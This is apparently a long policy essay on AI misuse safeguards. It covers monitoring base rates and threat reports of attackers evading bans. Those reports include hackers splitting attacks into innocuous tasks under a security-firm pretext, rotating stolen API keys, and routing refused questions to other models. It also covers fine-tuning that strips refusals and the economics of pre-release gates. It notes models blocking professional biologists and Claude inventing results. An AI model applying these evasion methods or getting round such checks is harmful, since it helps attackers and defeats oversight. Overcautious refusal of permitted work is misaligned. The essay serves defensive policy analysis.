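Even with complete records, monitoring has the same problem as filtering. Malicious requests are so rare that most flags fall on innocent users. In an invented example, customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a monitor catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones.

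- True flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False flags: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in 100 is true. Reviewers would need more than 800 hours to check every flag at five minutes each. A monitor that caught every malicious request would add only five true flags. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% would help far more, but about ten flags in 11 would still be false.

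Developers can improve these odds by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose one account sent all 100 malicious requests, while each ordinary account sent 1,000 harmless ones. The malicious account would get about 95 flags and an ordinary account about one. If false flags were random, investigators could review only the accounts with ten or more flags and almost never investigate an innocent user. In practice, false flags repeatedly hit the chemists and security researchers whose work filters also block by mistake.

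The advantage also disappears if the attacker spreads the 100 requests over 100 accounts, because each account then has at most one flag, like everybody else's. Attackers can get the same protection by hiding among a reseller's customers or by dividing the work between AI companies, so that no company sees all of it.

### What happened before the bans

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

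The hackers' sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the hackers had worked undisturbed. They had already broken into a handful of targets, taken data and apparently passed their access on to other teams, and banning Claude accounts could not remove intruders from those networks.

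Few break-ins succeeded, but this may be due to Claude's errors rather than to monitoring. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. They would not have had to do so with a more reliable model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. For a month, the activist used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and rotated them so that the requests blended in with the key owners' traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and set up a dark-web service where anyone could search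 by name for people linked to the targeted movement. A ban could prevent further attacks but could not make that information private again.

A ban may achieve little even when detection works, as a virology case from May 2026 shows. One of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. The work could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. It routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

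Anthropic banned the accounts, had partners take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began routing biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and no one has reported any harm.

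These evasions are common. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In a February 2026 report with the same title, OpenAI added that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

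### What the reports leave out

Threat reports describe the misuse that developers found and chose to publish. They don't show how much misuse went undetected, so a year with few cases could mean good safeguards or poor detection. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so those cases don't show which kinds of misuse are common.

Monitoring misses some misuse. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operation was producing daily material for a local radio station. In a separate case, an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and nothing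 within a single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. The studio used other companies' models for separate tasks, such as making profile pictures.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in the 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards may have worked, or attackers using those models may have hidden better. One case favours the first explanation. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities and switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. But Anthropic selects the cases and has a commercial interest in some of them, especially those about rivals copying its products. A developer could provide better evidence by having testers imitate known attackers and publishing the share its monitors catch.

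### Knowing the user instead of guessing

Developers who monitor usage have to infer a user's intent from text, and the text often does not reveal it, as with the phishing message that GPT-4 drafted in 2023. Identity checks and trusted access instead establish who the user is. Under trusted access, vetted users get a model with fewer safeguards while everyone else keeps the standard version.

According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may require users to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie when they use certain capabilities, when they are selected for routine checks, or after signs of abuse. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

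For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI runs a two-tier scheme called Daybreak.

| Company | Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools |
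| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with general-purpose models |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised break-in tests, with specialised hacking models |

Anthropic verifies applicants' identity or business registration and asks what security work they do. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, so vetting supplements monitoring. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which should make stolen credentials less useful.

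Individuals who apply to Daybreak must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. They also go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues that defenders need the abilities Daybreak provides before attackers use AI at scale.

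By that argument, the exclusions do harm. Freelance security testers, however skilled or honest, cannot apply for the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI offer for offensive testing. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers to get Anthropic's Red Team Access. Anthropic aims to review applications for that tier within two weeks but is running late. Its scheme also excludes users of its free plan. At OpenAI, an individual with Daybreak Blue still gets standard refusals from the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies warn that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

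Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, which leaves most researchers in the field with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic is setting up an access programme with the US government, but it has only begun to enrol participants. The block is aimed at other people, but it also restricts scientists outside the programme.

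Vetting also has limits, because a verified identity does not prove good intent. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some at credible institutions. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Criminals have also tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access schemes, and one group got past identity checks on financial and shopping sites. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's filters let most of the work through by design, since the same research could produce a painkiller or a poison. Despite the limits of vetting, Anthropic concluded from these two cases that trusted access was the only safe way to offer advanced biological help.

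### Which harms monitoring can stop

Monitoring works best against harms that build up slowly. Propaganda needs an audience to do harm, and a developer may see it before the public does. Anthropic closed an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles had attracted little attention, so monitoring probably prevented most of the harm. In the dating fraud, monitoring could only limit the harm, because thousands of people had already been talking to the fake profiles.

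Break-ins leave much less time to intervene. One criminal group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while Anthropic's investigation of the espionage campaign took ten days. For the first victims, monitoring mostly records what happened, although a quick warning can help them remove the intruder. Monitoring can protect later victims unless the attacker returns on another account.

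A biological weapon would take far longer to make, so investigators might have time to act before anyone is hurt. But the developer cannot take back advice it has already given, and a single missed case could do more damage than all the frauds and break-ins combined. In May 2026 Anthropic's monitoring uncovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan bird-flu experiments. Filters on the company's stronger models had already confined the work to its weakest ones, which provided mainly clerical help.

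## Fine-tuning, added tools and uses nobody foresaw

A developer designs its refusals, filters and monitoring for the model it has tested and the misuse it expects. After release, customers can train the model further, connect it to new tools, or use it in ways the developer never considered. Any of these can make a risk assessment of the model wrong, even if it was right at release.

### How a little training undoes refusals

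Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. A company might use its past emails to teach a model to answer customers in the company's style. With a hosted model, the customer uploads the examples and the provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers. The customer can use the copy but never sees its parameters.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service and tested it on 330 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received the worst grade.

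| Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, another harmless public dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the model different standing instructions with each dataset. Training on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training changes a model only superficially, because a handful of examples could outweigh the thousands or millions that developers use to teach it to refuse.

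The results for the harmless datasets matter more for ordinary customers. The researchers suggested that the model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. A firm that builds a chatbot for schoolchildren could therefore weaken its safeguards without knowing it. The researchers measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers would have helped anyone do serious harm.

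OpenAI was already screening customers' training data, but its screen stopped none of these fine-tuning jobs. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a stricter screen, it flagged all 100 openly harmful examples but none of the ten innocuous-looking ones. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the openly harmful training data cut the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the rate before fine-tuning.

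Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research and policy, concluded that hosted models which customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open models than policymakers had assumed. That is a fair conclusion about refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken in both kinds of model. But a fine-tuned hosted model still runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can filter its answers, monitor its traffic and shut it down.

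### What providers check now

OpenAI and Microsoft both check a fine-tuning job twice. They first run classifiers over the training data and reject the job if they find too much harmful content. After training, they test the new model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 categories for this test, including hate, self-harm and violence, and the company blocks any model that fails too many examples in one of them. No category names weapons or hacking, although "illicit" includes instructions for any illegal act. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) treats its results with a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, as an encouraging sign that the company had added safeguards to the service.

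The checks sometimes stop innocent customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a dataset that had passed its own moderation tool. Another customer, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, reports that a dataset passed the safety tests, but the same dataset later failed them. OpenAI issued a fix.

Skilled attackers can get past both checks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning that had evaded OpenAI's defences, along with five harmless fine-tunes. They had an AI agent audit each one. The agent could read the training data, question the model from before and after training, and design its own tests. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.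 An agent that could only run a standard safety test caught 19.4%.

The 56.2% is fragile because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-flag rate is a single audit. When the researchers allowed no false flags, the same agent caught just 6.2%, although one with fewer tools caught 45.3%. False flags would also outnumber true ones in practice. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-flag rate would raise about 18 false flags for each true one. That may be tolerable, since a provider handles far fewer fine-tuning jobs than chat requests and could have people review the flagged ones.

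Providers can also change the training itself. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) presents a method in which a second model, trained to refuse, filters the customer's data and guides the training. The method reduced harmful answers and improved performance on the customer's task.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, without giving a reason. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs after January 6, 2027. The platform now covers only older models: the GPT-4.1 family and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. The weakness that Qi and colleagues found therefore matters less for OpenAI's best models now than it did in 2023, when customers could fine-tune a model close to the frontier.

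A more lasting solution would be a model whose safeguards survive any further training, but nobody has built one. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind. The worst result for each model exceeded 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the models lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general test of ability.

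Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training works better than earlier defences against fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data with text related to biological threats removed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with earlier defences, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. This matters most for models with open weights, which anyone can fine-tune without a provider checking the job. But the models in the study could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would.

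### Abilities that arrive after release

A search tool is one example of what Anderljung and colleagues called a post-deployment enhancement, meaning anything that makes a model more capable after its release. They compared a model to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools. Anderljung and colleagues listed five techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further on examples of a task | Detecting propaganda after training on labelled samples |
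| Chain-of-thought prompting | The user asks the model to reason in steps | Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question |
| Use of external tools | The model can call on other software | A calculator or search engine |
| Automated prompt engineering | A model writes and compares prompts to find the best one | Working out which instruction would have produced a given set of answers |
| Foundation model programs | Programmers build the model into a larger piece of software | LangChain, a toolkit for such programs |

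Only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. With the other four, the model remains exactly the one that the developer tested.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such techniques are worth. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, then

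compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, programmers put GPT-3.5 inside a program that had it draft several solutions to a coding problem, test them, analyze its failures and continue with the most promising attempts. On a standard programming test, this system scored higher than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the program helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. The program needed no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much computation to solve each problem.

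Most of the techniques the researchers reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough because the researchers worked from other people's published results, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used for either model. A gain also applies only to the task used to measure it, so the gain in arithmetic from giving a model a calculator does not apply to chemistry.

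A risk assessment can go out of date even if nobody alters the model. Suppose that models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations can give dangerous help with some task. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, correctly finds that it is too weak to be dangerous, and releases it. A year later, someone publishes a technique that improves performance on that task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. With that technique, the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and can give dangerous help.

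Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous. To allow for a gain of 5 in the example, the line would have to move down to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Any allowance would be a guess, because researchers often combine techniques and Davidson and colleagues could not say how much the gains add up to. A wrong guess would either let some dangerous models through or hold back harmless ones.

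Developers of hosted models can also use filters to check requests, since these pass through the developers' servers whatever program a customer builds around the model. They can repeat the assessment when a new technique appears, as the white paper recommended, and restrict the model if necessary.

### Misuse that OpenAI did not predict

People also use abilities the developer already knows about in ways the developer didn't expect. OpenAI began giving outside programmers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Based on its research, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, and others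 were role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had used long articles. A pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies, and the company came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. It also admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse on subjects where it had no clear policy, and that standard academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing.

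OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that releasing models was a good way to learn about them. Its account of its mistaken predictions is still credible, because admitting them did not make the company look good. But the surprises it describes were fairly mild, such as medical spam. Learning from experience is acceptable for harms like that, but not for a biological weapon.

Anderljung and colleagues also wrote in the 2023 white paper that releasing models to "subsets of users" had been a key way of learning what the models could and could not do, and that users had often exceeded developers' expectations. They mentioned one user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that a certain nonsense word made it malfunction.

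### The cost of blocking a use that is both good and bad

Engineers and policymakers call an ability dual-use if it serves good and bad ends alike, as copywriting does for companies and propagandists. Blocking such an ability means losing its benefits too. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, named this the "misuse-use tradeoff" and proposed multiplying two ratios to judge whether a restriction is worthwhile:

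- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a legitimate use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses affected ÷ share of legitimate uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

If the product is greater than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. (The paper's text at one point turns the second ratio upside down, but its formula has it this way round.)

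Suppose one copywriting request in 1,000 comes from a propagandist, and each piece of propaganda does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary text does good. The value ratio is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. A filter that blocks half the propaganda and 5% of everything else has a targetedness ratio of 10. The product of the two ratios is 0.2, so the filter does five times as much harm as it prevents.

Now suppose the same filter guards against biological weapons. Only one request in 100,000 is malicious, but the average harm from answering one is a million times the benefit of an ordinary answer. The value ratio is 10 and the product is 100. Even a ban on all such requests, malicious or not, with a targetedness ratio of 1, would prevent more harm than the benefit it gave up. However, the result depends almost entirely on the estimate of harm, and nobody has good data for estimating the harm of a rare catastrophe.

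Anderljung and Hazell considered limits on a model's abilities a blunt tool, because someone who acts later, such as an email provider or the police, knows more about what a person has done with the model's output and can respond more precisely. They thought such limits were justified when later measures would not be enough, when the possible harm was great, or when a limit would barely affect legitimate users. Their clearest case was the design of new toxins, because it is hard to protect people once someone has made a chemical weapon. Even there, they expected other controls, such as having chemical suppliers screen orders, to matter more than restrictions on AI.

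### Can a test of the model find harm that depends on its use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument about context much further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They wrote that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

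Their main example was phishing. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the malicious part in a linked web page that the model never sees. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They made a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly.

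Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences belong outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They argued that testers should accept that people can misuse any model, and concentrate on warning early of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also wanted outsiders to lead this testing, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot fix.

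On this view, the regulator would examine the model before release, but the harm would come from circumstances that arise only afterwards. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. Frontier AI researchers instead ask what a model could do in general, such as whether it could explain how to make a bomb.

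Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of the 2023 white paper, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

A correction to the original essay supports this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person has consented, so the only safe course is to refuse requests for sexual images of a person whether or not they have. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that many developers reasonably accept that restriction, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. This is the same misuse-use tradeoff, since a model does not need to know the context if society is willing to give up the legitimate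 uses as well.

Later experience with biology partly supports each side. Anthropic's filters stopped nearly all of the testers' attacks while refusing very little ordinary traffic, so a developer can make dangerous help much harder to get without refusing everything. But its Fable models also turn away professional biologists, which is close to the overreach that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They also expected developers to spot misuse more easily from an account's history than from a single request, and the developers' threat reports support this.

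Whether their argument defeats a gate depends on what the gate tests for. A regulator doesn't need to test a model to find out whether anyone will use it for phishing, because someone always will. But testers can at least investigate whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen far more than existing sources do. They can do this without knowing who the users will be, and the question resembles the early-warning work that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend. Their essay is a strong argument against a gate for everyday misuse such as fraud, spam and propaganda, but a much weaker one against a gate for a few extreme abilities, where defences outside the model might fail and one failure could be disastrous.

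Unforeseen uses are a problem for any pre-release review, though. OpenAI knew GPT-3 better than anyone and prepared for disinformation, but people also used the model for medical spam. A regulator who read OpenAI's risk assessment in 2020 would probably have prepared for disinformation too. The more often users surprise developers, the less anyone can rely on safeguards designed in advance, and the less a regulator can learn from a single inspection before release.

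### Releasing a model in stages

If wide use reveals problems that laboratories miss, a developer can widen access gradually and learn from each group of users before admitting the next. OpenAI, for example, at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. It gave GPT-3 to a small group in a private trial, studied new kinds of use with a few customers, and removed the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now lists as a principle "iterative deployment", in which the company learns from each system how to make the next one safe.

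Staged release limits the damage from an unforeseen problem, because fewer people have access when it occurs. It also lets a regulator make several decisions based on experience instead of a single decision based on predictions. A law could, for example, require a developer to report what it had learned from 10,000 users before giving a million people access.

Small trials, however, miss rare events. If one user in 10,000 would discover a particular dangerous use, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a user. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 users. Developers also often choose customers they trust for early trials. These customers may find unexpected abilities and faults but are unlikely to behave like criminals.

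A stage can also be too short to reveal what a model can do. Researchers discovered the benefits of step-by-step prompting long after OpenAI first gave outsiders access to GPT-3, so a trial lasting a few weeks would probably have missed them. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot return to an earlier stage of release.

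## Acting before or after release: when each works better

Staged release lets a developer make a mistake, learn from it and fix it before it affects many people. The case for requiring approval before release rests on the fear that the first serious mistake will do too much harm for this approach to be acceptable. Weak safeguards alone don't show which approach is better. Knife makers and email providers can do little to stop a determined criminal from misusing their products, and governments leave most of the resulting harm to the police and the courts. Yet governments require advance approval for airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors. Safeguards sometimes fail in both groups, so there must be another reason for treating them differently.

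### Lawsuits or safety rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, people choose their own precautions but must compensate anyone they harm. Under safety regulation, an authority tells them in advance what precautions to take. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that decide which works better:

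- Knowledge of the risk. If the people running the activity understand it better than the authority does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- Ability to pay. A firm has little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could ever pay for.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each lose too little to sue.
- Administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only after something goes wrong, while a regulator costs money all the time.

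Shavell thought existing practice broadly followed this logic. Courts deal with most ordinary accidents, and regulators directly control serious hazards to health and the environment.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the second and third factors into a formula. A firm spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimises

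*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

A firm that has only lawsuits to worry about minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (chance of a lawsuit) × (*h* or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller).

The firm therefore takes precautions that would suit a smaller accident. Suppose an accident could do $1 trillion of harm, the firm has $300 billion, and there is a 50% chance that victims sue. The firm will prepare as if the accident would do $150 billion of harm, 15% of the true amount.

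The regulator in the model, by contrast, cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Shavell found that combining regulation and liability generally works best when lawsuits provide some of the right incentive but not all of it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the riskiest firms will exceed it to avoid being sued. If firms have very little to fear from lawsuits, liability adds nothing to the standard.

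### How the factors apply to a developer

A frontier developer knows far more about its model than any official does. It chose the training data, built the filters and, if it hosts the model, can study how people use it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They recommended that early laws set broad principles and that regulators closely oversee how companies apply them. They also assumed that officials are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules. If so, reviewing individual models is more promising than imposing one technical standard on all of them.

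However, Shavell also extended his model to a case where the regulator had information that firms lacked, and showed that a rule could then correct for firms that underestimated the risk. Similarly, a government may know more than an AI company about which hostile groups are looking for help with a weapon, and how close they are to building one.

A developer's ability to compensate victims depends on the kind of harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that firms as well as individuals can cause harm that exceeds their assets and insurance. The largest AI companies could compensate the victims of a dating fraud or a stolen database but not those of a pandemic, and smaller developers would run out of money much sooner.

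The risk that developers will escape lawsuits is serious whether the harm is small or large. Attackers already divide their work among several companies' models, so a victim may never learn which model helped. If the attacker ran a downloaded model, the developer has no logs of its use. Even a victim who identified the model would have to persuade a court to hold its developer liable for another person's crime.

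Because there are few frontier developers, administrative cost favours regulation over lawsuits. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) reports estimates that lawyers' fees and other legal costs consume a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A regulator would have to pay for reviews even in years without accidents, but it would have only a few models to review.

A developer has fairly good reasons to be careful about everyday harms if victims can identify and sue it. Those reasons weaken as the possible harm gets larger and harder to trace.

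### How they apply to the person misusing the model

Usually only users know their own intentions. This favours punishing people for what they do, since an authority that tried to approve each user in advance would have to investigate millions of innocent people to find a few dangerous ones. Because of their cost, identity checks are practical for a small group that wants hacking tools or advanced biological help, but much less so for everyone who uses a chatbot.

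The other two factors strongly support prevention. Few criminals could pay for the harm caused by a major attack, and many would never face a court. The state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025 were beyond the reach of their victims' courts, and the activist who attacked European political parties in 2026 used stolen credentials to avoid being identified. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for people who cannot pay, because prison can deter someone who has no money to lose. But it does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or whose government will protect them.

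When a wrongdoer cannot pay, the law can make someone with influence over the wrongdoer pay instead. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, argued that customers who use a product to hurt somebody else should bear the cost if they can afford it. If they have too little money, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall can be more efficient. An AI company that had to cover the damages its criminal customers couldn't pay would have a reason to improve its filters and monitoring. But the company can also go bankrupt, so this does not solve the problem for the largest harms.

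Shavell's factors therefore support safety rules for frontier developers where the possible harm is extreme. They don't by themselves support requiring approval before release, because a government could instead require strong filters, inspect developers after release and fine those that hadn't complied.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A gate prevents harm only if it stops a dangerous model and nobody would have stopped the harm in time without it. It also costs money and sometimes blocks a model that would have been fine. It adds value when

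*q* × *s* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B* + *c*.

The letters stand for:

- *q*: the chance that a release is dangerous
- *s*: the chance that the gate catches a dangerous release
- *H*: the harm a dangerous release would do if nobody intervened
- *r*: the share of *H* that lands before later action can stop it
- *f*: the chance that the gate blocks an acceptable model
- *B*: the value of an acceptable model
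- *c*: the cost of the gate for each release

Suppose 2% of releases are dangerous and would each do $100 billion of harm, and the gate catches half of them. It also blocks 10% of acceptable models, each worth $5 billion, and costs $0.2 billion per release. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

If 80% of the harm would occur before anyone could act, the gate prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 billion = $0.8 billion of harm per release. It costs 0.98 × 0.1 × $5 billion + $0.2 billion = $0.69 billion, so it is worth having. If only 20% of the harm would occur that early, the gate prevents $0.2 billion of harm, which is less than it costs.

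The break-even point is 69%, and it moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Smallest *r* that justifies the gate |
|---|---|
| No change | 69% |
| A dangerous release does $1 trillion of harm | 7% |
| The gate catches 90% of dangerous releases | 38% |
| A wrongly blocked model loses $1 billion, because the gate only delays it | 30% |
| Only 0.2% of releases are dangerous | No value is high enough |

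The last row shows why people who consider catastrophe very unlikely reject a gate, whatever they think about jailbreaks. But *q* and *H* affect the value of every safety measure, including fines and recalls. The choice between acting before and after release depends on *r*. Two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about the gate because only one expects a developer to notice a problem and withdraw the model in time.

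The formula leaves out two effects. First, blocking a dangerous model also prevents whatever good it would have done, so the formula slightly overstates the gate's value. Second, developers that expect a review may test more thoroughly and fix problems beforehand, which would reduce *q* and prevent harm even if the gate never rejected a model. Fines and lawsuits can have this second effect too. The values of *s* and *f* depend on how well testers can tell dangerous models from acceptable ones.

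### How much harm lands first

For misuse that does steady damage, *r* is the time it takes to stop the misuse divided by the time it would otherwise have lasted. A fraud that would have run for 50 weeks but is stopped after ten has an *r* of 20%. For a single large attack, *r* is the chance that no one intervenes while the attack can still be stopped.

It can be too late to prevent harm by acting on a model long before anyone is hurt. Once someone has instructions for making a pathogen, prevention depends on the police, suppliers of laboratory materials and the attacker's incompetence. Break-ins can reach the same point within hours.

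The law can also slow a response. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that US licensing rules would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. Anyone with such an interest is normally entitled to notice and a hearing before the government takes it away. Outside an emergency, the government may therefore find it easier to refuse a release than to reverse one.

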